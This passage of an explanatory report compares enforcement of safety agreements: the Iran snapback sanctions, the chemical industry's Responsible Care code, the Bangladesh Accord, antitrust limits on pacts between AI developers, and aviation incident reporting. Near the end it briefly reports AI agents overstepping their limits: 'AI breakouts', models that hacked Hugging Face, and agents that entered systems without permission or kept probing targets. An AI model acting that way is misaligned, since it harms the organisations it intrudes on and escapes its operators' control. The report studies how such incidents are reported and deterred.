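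The snapback power was also due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. By the summer of 2025 the Europeans had to use it, get the Council to extend it or let it lapse. Meanwhile, on 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its basic inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

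On 28 August the three governments notified the Council. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an agreement on inspection procedures with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. But its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then said the agreement guaranteed access only to the Bushehr power station for the time being, according to *Iran's Deal With UN Nuclear Watchdog Not Enough To Halt Snapback* (2025).

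On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the snapback until 18 April 2026, described in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired.

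### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. Russia and China deny that the measures are in force. At a Security Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the United States could not start the snapback because it had left the deal, and that the Europeans had lost the right to do so through their own violations (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*).

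There was also a dispute over procedure. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), a complaint must start in the joint commission. The Europeans replied that they had taken that step in January 2020, according to a report from the United Nations (2025). The 2015 text set no limit on how old such a complaint could be.

This disagreement has weakened enforcement. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that in April Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report violations. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The snapback had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but the bodies that enforce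 them still needed ordinary votes.

The veto did not cancel the sanctions, and governments that accept them can enforce them without a UN panel. France suggested that it would look for other ways to enforce them. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions one precedent, the monitoring team that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024. But Iran can still trade with Russia and China, which do not recognise the sanctions, much as Italy could buy from countries outside the League of Nations in 1935.

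### What inspectors could see

Critics of penalties expect a threatened party to become less open. Iran is a rare case in which outsiders recorded its openness at each stage:

| Period | What the IAEA could inspect |
|---|---|
| February 2006 to January 2016, before the deal took effect | Declared sites, without the Additional Protocol |
| January 2016 to February 2021, snapback available | Declared sites, plus the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring |
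| February 2021 to 12 June 2025, snapback still available | Declared sites, including enrichment plants, but not centrifuge workshops |
| 13 June to 27 August 2025, after the first strikes | Nothing until inspectors returned to Bushehr on 27 August |
| 28 August to 27 September 2025, the 30-day notice | Bushehr and, by early October, one research reactor in Tehran |
| 28 September 2025 to 27 February 2026, sanctions restored | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but no bombed site |
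| From 28 February 2026, after new strikes | Bushehr only |

The table draws mainly on the IAEA's September 2025 report and three later ones: *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its February 2026 successor of the same title, and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026).

Inspectors had their widest access while the snapback was available and Iran was receiving sanctions relief. The severe penalty therefore did not stop Iran from opening its sites. It may not have persuaded Iran to open them either, because the relief gave Iran a strong reason to do so.

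Inspectors first lost substantial access in February 2021, almost three years after the American withdrawal and more than four before the snapback. In June 2022 Iran also removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal, and the agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) also traces the decline in access to the American withdrawal. Iran was also enriching uranium well beyond the deal's limits. The agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 441 kg enriched to 60 per cent.

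The dates leave little doubt that the strikes caused the next loss. Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let them examine it on 13 June. The bombing began that morning, and the agency cancelled the visit and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. All this happened before the Europeans notified the Council.

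The snapback's own effect is harder to isolate. Iran had threatened to suspend the Cairo agreement if the sanctions returned, but it formally ended the agreement only on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Inspections increased after the sanctions returned. During the notice period, the agency had asked to visit four facilities in Tehran and to make seven inspections at Isfahan, and Iran had allowed only one of these visits. By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction.

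The increase in inspections is hard to reconcile with the claim that using the snapback ended all remaining cooperation. But it does not necessarily mean that the sanctions made Iran more open. Inspectors had been away for months, routine checks were overdue, and Iran was preparing for talks with the United States, which took place in February. The inspections stopped again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel launched new attacks.

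### Pressure, or the end of cooperation?

Supporters of the snapback can cite two successes. It helped make the deal possible, and the threat of using it may have hastened the Cairo agreement, which Iran signed 12 days into the notice period, after two months in which inspectors had seen nothing. But the IAEA had been negotiating with Iran since July, and Iran did not concede enough to satisfy the governments making the threat.

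The opposing case rests mainly on the bombed sites, where most of the important evidence lies. In Cairo, Iran had agreed to report on those sites and the nuclear material in them. If the Europeans had extended the deadline, Iran might eventually have produced that report. Once the sanctions returned, Iran ended the Cairo agreement and the Europeans had no further penalty to withhold. They could still offer to lift the sanctions, but that would now require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

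But Iran had not opened any bombed site before the snapback, and it has since given the strikes as its main reason for refusing. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were impossible under continuing threats of attack, and that removing those threats would allow more cooperation. It also called the restored sanctions void in the same exchange. Iran's explanation is not conclusive, because it had reasons to blame its attackers, but it fits the order in which access was lost.

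The strikes also gave Iran a reason for secrecy unrelated to sanctions. Inspecting a bombed plant would reveal what had survived and could help an enemy choose its next targets. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested in November 2026 that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A party that expects a fine for admitting a breach may still admit it if hiding it would bring a worse penalty, but it has much less reason to do so if the admission might guide an attack.

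The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But the snapback had already restored the old sanctions, and any new ones would face Russian and Chinese vetoes.

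In mid-November Gharibabadi said inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and the United States met Iran's demands. Three days later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). The agency still did not know where the 441 kg of highly enriched uranium was, which could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

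## Safety agreements among companies, with and without enforceable penalties

Companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce against them, whereas Russia and China can refuse to recognise the sanctions on Iran because no court can force them to comply. When American chemical companies adopted a safety code in 1989, they chose to uphold it through persuasion rather than enforceable contracts. Clothing brands signed an enforceable contract in 2013 that let trade unions take them to arbitration over unsafe factories in Bangladesh. AI developers could try either approach, although competition law limits what rivals may promise each other.

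### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

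King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked. US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with outsiders, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much each plant should emit, given its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than this counted as a poor performer.

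Members tended to be larger and better known than outsiders, but also dirtier than their peers. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The decline accelerated mostly because of outsiders, whose annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. Members also improved more slowly than outsiders when King and Lenox compared companies within the same branch of the industry, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore found no sign that the code made members improve faster, and some evidence, though weaker, that they improved more slowly.

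King and Lenox blame free riding, because a company could adopt the code on paper and use its membership to deflect criticism. They also consider whether the cause was more thorough emissions reporting by members, or public attention that the code drew to companies outside it. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants.

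The code did better on accidents than on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and about 0.7 by another. The code probably did better here because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers likewise have their own reasons to prevent failures that embarrass their customers, but fewer reasons to give up a lead over competitors.

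The code also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. This helped members, but it may have weakened the outside pressure that was supposed to substitute for penalties.

### Certification and expulsion

From 1996 the association gave the names of lagging members to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*), but the association maintained that it had expelled nobody.

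In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. King was more positive in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writing that the association had added outside checks and a system of discipline, and that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals.

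Both accounts can be true, since a company can have a certified management system and still pollute as much as before. Nash had noticed this weakness in the voluntary checks that came before certification. Those checks established that a company had a plan for, say, a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer has a testing procedure may learn equally little about its models.

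The trade association for chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, was stricter. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in an outside review, and nine more for refusing on-site audits after it made these compulsory in 1998. Nash attributes this firmness to the manufacturers, which had to check their distributors under Responsible Care and could take their business elsewhere. Nash hypothesizes that safety codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

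### A contract between clothing brands and unions

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people, many of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and trade unions began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract covering the brands' supplier factories. A committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives ran it, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

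The Accord worked through the brands' purchasing power:

1. An independent safety inspector examined each factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports.
2. The inspector sent a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and published it within six.
3. The brands required the factory to make repairs by set deadlines.
4. If the factory refused, the brands warned it and eventually stopped buying from it.

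Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes this last step as critical to enforcement. The factory owners would lose orders even though they had not signed the Accord. In return, the brands had to negotiate prices that made repairs affordable, or help in another way, such as with loans. They also promised to keep ordering from the main factories for two years if this was commercially viable. Each brand contributed up to $500,000 a year to run the programme.

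A factory with a dangerous building could keep its customers if it admitted inspectors and fixed what they found, but it lost its orders if it refused inspection or repairs. The signatories also agreed to seek a protocol to keep the public reports from harming factories that cooperated fully. These terms gave owners less reason to hide problems, though owners who could not afford the repairs still had a reason to do so.

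The brands faced a different penalty. If a union accused a brand of breaking the contract, the committee had 21 days to decide the dispute by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The parties had agreed in advance on this binding process, but not on how much a violator would pay.

By 2018 inspectors had examined more than 1,600 factories, which had corrected roughly 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. Without a comparison group, it is not possible to tell from these figures how much of this repair work the threat of arbitration caused.

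### The two arbitrations and what followed

The unions brought the first arbitrations in 2016, against two brands. They alleged that the brands had neither made factories carry out repairs on time nor ensured that the factories could afford them. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their written reply.

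IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The repair money comes to about $13,000 per factory, a small sum for a multinational company. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) says the two settlements together covered over 200 factories.

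According to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*, the tribunal kept both brands' names confidential. The public could read about a factory's missing fire doors but could not find out which brands the unions had accused. The arbitrations therefore showed other brands that the unions would bring claims under the contract, but added little public embarrassment.

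The brands and unions made the arbitration procedure more specific when they renewed the contract. The 2013 text did not say where an arbitration would take place or who would administer it. The *2018 Accord full text* named The Hague as the place and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator.

The enforceable terms did not stop the Accord from growing. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 40 brands and retailers signed at first, and 220 had joined by July 2015. More than 190 signed the 2018 renewal, and over 175 joined its 2021 successor within a year. By September 2026 there were 300 signatories, and the programme had expanded to Pakistan.

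The factories resisted more. A supplier that had lost its eligibility went to court, and Bangladesh's High Court moved to end the Accord's operations in the country. After a compromise in 2019, a national council took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners sit on the council alongside brands and unions, so the inspected companies now help govern the inspectors. The brands' obligations to the unions remain legally binding.

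### The brands that refused

Campaigners had proposed a similar agreement before the disaster. Gap helped write the text but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own factory monitoring instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the agreement needed four signatories to take effect, so it was still inactive when Rana Plaza collapsed. Many brands signed afterwards, more because of the disaster than because they felt differently about penalties.

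Gap said in May 2013 that it would sign the Accord if the parties changed how they resolved disputes, because it feared lawsuits in American courts. That July, Gap, Walmart and other North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and suspended factories that failed to make repairs. But no union was a party to it, so unions could not take its members to arbitration.

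This is unusually direct evidence that an enforceable penalty can keep companies out of an agreement. But the companies that left still worked on factory safety through the Alliance. When it closed in 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs, a rate similar to the Accord's. This suggests that the threat of losing orders, which both programmes used against factories, mattered more for repairs than the threat of arbitration against brands. The comparison is imperfect because the Alliance assessed its own work, many factories supplied members of both groups, and Alliance members might have promised less if the Accord had not set a standard for them to match.

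### Why the brands accepted more than the chemical companies

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Bangladesh Accord from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Chemical companies | Clothing brands and unions |
| Who checked compliance | Each company, with optional outside checks from 1994 | An independent inspector |
| Published results | No detailed findings | A report on each factory |
| Who judged a breach | A board of industry executives | A joint committee, then arbitrators |
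| What a violator could lose | Its membership | A brand, money; a factory, its orders |

The most important difference was that unions had also signed the Bangladesh agreement. The chemical association depended on its members' fees, and a company that disliked the rules could leave. Its board consisted of executives who would have had to punish their peers and might one day face the same punishment. The unions had no such reason to avoid punishing companies, because their members worked in the buildings.

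A chemical company would have had to rebuild its own plants, while the Accord mostly disrupted factories that the brands did not own. The brands' contributions were capped, and all signatories faced similar demands, so no brand had to raise its standards alone. These features made the penalty easier to accept, but they would be hard to reproduce for AI developers, which would have to restrain their own work.

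King and Lenox cite nuclear power as an industry that did restrain itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Because a government agency could punish the operators, they did not have to punish each other.

### What a contract between AI developers could contain

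Suppose developers A and B from the opening example turned their promise to run a safety test into a contract. If A skipped the test, it would gain 100 and B's earnings would fall by 200, from 300 to 100. The contract could require A to pay a fixed sum, which lawyers call agreed or liquidated damages, if it broke its promise.

American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss caused by the breach, but not if it is so large that it amounts to a punishment. A court might therefore accept 200, B's loss, but that sum deters A only if the chance of paying it is greater than one in two. With the earlier chances of detection (50 per cent) and enforcement (40 per cent), the sum would have to exceed 500. Even if arbitration raised the chance of enforcement to 90 per cent, it would have to exceed 222. If an auditor inside the company also caught 80 per cent of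 breaches, 200 would be enough, because A's expected penalty would be 144, more than the 100 it gains by cheating. The public's losses from an accident would not normally justify a larger sum, because the public is not a party to the contract.

The developers could instead pay deposits, like the participants in Cherry and McEvoy's experiments, but a court might treat the loss of an excessive deposit as a punishment too. The developers would also have to agree in the contract where the money goes. A forfeited deposit could pay for the skipped test and for independent safety research instead of going to B. Most of the money from the Bangladesh settlement was similarly spent on repairs.

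Arbitration needs someone willing to bring a claim. Rivals might accuse each other for commercial advantage, or stay silent because they have also broken the agreement. A contract modelled on the Accord would give the right to bring claims to an outsider with a reason to use it, such as a body representing employees or a research organisation with secure funding. It would also need clearer standards than AI pledges have now. Engineers largely agree on what makes a building safe, but AI researchers have no comparable code. The first enforceable duties might have to be simple, such as giving an auditor specified records by a set date.

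Developers could also exclude a violator from something they share, such as Project Glasswing. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how Anthropic gives the project's members access to its Mythos Preview model to search for security flaws. But a developer that lost access to security tools might become more dangerous. Taking away a commercial benefit, such as a certificate that customers look for, would be safer.

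Nash's hypothesis suggests another arrangement, in which large customers enforce the rules. Banks, hospitals and governments could agree to buy only from developers that admit inspectors and fix what they find. The customers would then play the role of the clothing brands, and the developers that of the factories. This arrangement would have little effect on a model that a developer uses only internally.

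### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A penalty would make a safety pledge more credible, but it makes the antitrust problem worse, because price-fixing cartels also need a way to detect and punish members that break the agreement.

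Good intentions are not a complete defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. Excluding a violator carries a further risk, since competitors would be acting together against a rival. In his speech *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, then chairman of the FTC, supported legitimate self-regulation but said that the authorities would not accept efforts "designed to exclude innovative rivals". King and Lenox cite competition law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

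Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and the other developers would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. They considered four versions, which relied on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and the law. They recognised that competition law might prevent this kind of coordination. A shared auditor would reduce direct dealings between rivals, but the developers would still be agreeing with each other to stop work.

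That risk materialized on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The alleged agreement consists largely of Amodei's essay of 12 September and public replies from the other companies' leaders. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. It can be disputed whether those statements amount to an agreement, but a signed contract with penalties clearly would, and the companies would have to defend its terms.

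The companies disagree about whether they need protection. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them, and Anthropic proposed a limited waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Each could be right about a different kind of agreement. Sharing test methods is much easier to defend than jointly delaying products, and punishing a rival that refuses to delay is riskier than either.

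Officials have offered little reassurance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors through compliance costs. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department sought comments on new ones in February 2026, but AI Central reported after the consultation closed in May that they had not issued any.

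Some critics of the industry also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in mid-November whether existing law could accommodate a joint slowdown or the slowdown would need special protection.

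Each developer might lower the risk by signing a separate contract with an independent body, which would hold the deposits and judge breaches. No developer would then decide whether to punish a competitor. But if the developers had first agreed among themselves to sign, a court could still treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

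## Aviation incident reporting and protection from punishment

Near-accidents in aviation are harder to discover than a missing fire door in a Bangladeshi factory, which inspectors could find without the owner's help. Often the only people who know that an accident nearly happened are the pilots or air traffic controllers who nearly caused it, and they could lose their licences for admitting it. The United States and Denmark therefore promise not to punish most people who report their own mistakes. The two countries' records are useful evidence about openness, which the race models leave out and the laboratory experiments could not test.

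### A near miss that other airlines never heard about

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

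The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run its planned national reporting system. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it did so because it recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send NASA a report. A NASA analyst reads it and removes whatever could identify the people involved. According to an FAA circular, the reporter's name is on a separate strip, which NASA uses if it needs to ask questions and then returns without keeping a copy. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and sends alerts about hazards to organisations that can fix them.

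Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* explains that if the FAA learns of a violation other than through the pilot's report, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence, and it is unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

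NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Around 2002 it received an average of about 30,000 reports a year, according to PSQH, a magazine about patient safety. American air traffic has not quadrupled since then, so people must be reporting a larger share of what they see. These figures measure willingness to report better than they measure safety, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

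### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of its incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Fear of punishment also kept air traffic controllers from reporting aircraft that had come too close together. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, and parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

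The Danish system, which SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes in detail, differs from the American one:

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Compulsory, with a fine for failing to report |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The aviation authority, which must keep it confidential |
| Deadline for protection | 10 days | 72 hours |
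| Protection | No fine or suspension, but the violation can stay on record | No prosecution or discipline based on the report |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |

Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the reform and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists that used figures from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. Denmark's official account, published as ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), gives similar numbers. The authority received 3,617 reports across aviation in 2002, and about 24 per cent, roughly 870, concerned air traffic. Reports from pilots, who had filed more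 reports than controllers before the reform, rose by over 75 per cent.

Most of the new reports in Denmark concerned smaller problems that controllers had not reported before, so the 65-fold rise in one year does not mean that the airspace became that much more dangerous. Reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. If about 45 such cases had also occurred the year before, controllers had been reporting one in three.

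Immunity cannot explain all of the increase in reports, because the reform also made reporting compulsory. But the fall in reports after 1997 came when confidentiality ended, before the duty to report changed. Reports also fell in the Netherlands after an incident in 1998, when a Delta aircraft had to abandon its take-off from Amsterdam because a tug was pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which did not clear them but imposed no punishment. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that reports from Dutch controllers nevertheless fell by half, apparently because the prospect of a trial deterred them.

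The Danish reports also helped the authority find hazards. Aircraft were entering runways when they should not, mainly in leisure flying and at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The authority still received an average of about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so a general drop in reporting probably does not explain the fall. Private pilots in particular, however, may have become less willing to report.

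### Which conduct deserves a penalty?

The principle behind the Danish law is called just culture. It encourages people to report safety problems and makes clear in advance which behaviour will still bring punishment. GAIN Working Group E distinguishes four kinds of conduct, which could apply to an AI safety test as follows:

| Conduct | Example at an AI developer | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
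| Human error | An engineer tests the wrong version of a model | Fix the procedure |
| Negligence | A team overlooks a warning that it should have noticed | Disputed; often retraining |
| Recklessness | A manager knows the test probably failed and releases the model anyway | Punishment |
| Deliberate violation | The company skips the test to beat a rival | Punishment |

Investigators can use a substitution test to separate an understandable error from a culpable one. They ask whether someone equally competent and well motivated would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. The test is less reliable when a whole industry is careless, because the substitute would be careless too.

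Negligence is the hardest case. One argument for punishing it is that the threat of a penalty makes people take more care before they act. The argument against is that a penalty cannot deter people from taking a risk they do not notice. The argument for punishment is stronger for a company than for a tired air traffic controller, because a company decides in advance how much to spend on checking its work.

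Denmark now penalises the failure to report an aviation mistake rather than the mistake itself, and it can also punish officials who reveal a reporter's identity. An AI pledge could likewise set penalties for developers that hide incidents and for auditors that leak honest reports to competitors.

Developer A's choice shows how large the difference between the two penalties must be. Suppose A discovers that it accidentally tested the wrong version of a model. As in the opening example, B has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and a breach that comes to light has a 40 per cent chance of being punished. If the penalty is 600 whether or not A reports the mistake, silence has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × 600 = 120. Reporting makes discovery certain and raises the expected cost to 0.4 × 600 = 240, so A keeps quiet. A gains by reporting only if

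penalty for a reported mistake < p × penalty for a hidden one

where p is the chance of detection. With p at 0.5, the penalty for a reported mistake must be below 300. If p falls to 0.2, it must be below 120. The harder a breach is to detect, the closer the parties must come to full immunity for those who report it.

If the same immunity covered deliberate breaches, the pledge would not deter them. A could skip the test, gain 100, report itself and pay nothing. But if only honest mistakes qualify, A has a reason to describe a deliberate breach as a mistake, and someone has to judge which it was. That is difficult even in aviation. In the case Shackelford describes, a pilot lost the waiver because the conduct, though not deliberate, was not "inadvertent" either.

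Eurocontrol's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006), guidance from Europe's air traffic organisation, says that a very small proportion of unsafe acts are deliberate. Chayes and Chayes made a similar assumption about treaty breaches. This assumption may be less true of AI companies in a race, where skipping a test can be worth a lot of money.

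### Where immunity can fail

Immunity can protect people who keep making dangerous mistakes. The American waiver limits this because the finding of a violation stays on a pilot's record and rules out another waiver for five years. But a pilot whom the FAA never catches can file any number of reports, and NASA doesn't keep the names that would reveal a pattern. In Danish air traffic control, investigators know who filed each report and can tell managers if a controller's competence is declining. Managers may then retrain the controller or remove them from duty, but not as a punishment. An AI scheme would need a similar power to make a developer stop using an unsafe model, even when the developer pays no fine.

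A regulator's promise of immunity also may not bind prosecutors, and the Dutch case shows how much one prosecution can damage a reporting system. American AI developers face several authorities. A federal agency could agree not to use a company's report, but a state attorney general could still investigate the same incident, and the victims could still sue.

Most of the aviation evidence concerns individuals, whereas AI pledges bind companies. A closer precedent is the FAA's policy, announced in March 1990, of forgoing civil penalties for some violations that airlines disclosed themselves (Prentice, 1999, *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*). But airlines have less to gain from secrecy than AI developers might. An airline gains no technical lead by hiding a near miss, and its own crew will be on board if the same mistake later causes a crash. A developer that hides a breach may keep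 a lead over its rivals, while most of the harm falls on other people.

Aviation also has independent witnesses. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar without waiting for the pilot's report, while the public knew nothing of recent AI breakouts until the companies chose to disclose them. If a developer has almost no chance of being caught, even complete immunity gives it little reason to come forward, because it is already unlikely to be punished for staying silent. Protected reporting therefore also needs auditors, preserved records or whistleblowers.

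### Protection for companies that report AI incidents

Researchers had begun adapting these systems to AI before the incidents of 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and identified seven design choices, including who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, companies and governments started making more specific proposals.

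In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft is explicitly modelled on NASA's system. Members would report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information or kept probing a real target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report some near misses and preserve the prompts, permissions and records of what the AI agent did.

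A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, the member would publish preliminary findings within 30 days, then give an update on repairs within 90. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its model had mistaken a real website for a simulation. The rule leaves open whether intent should affect punishment.

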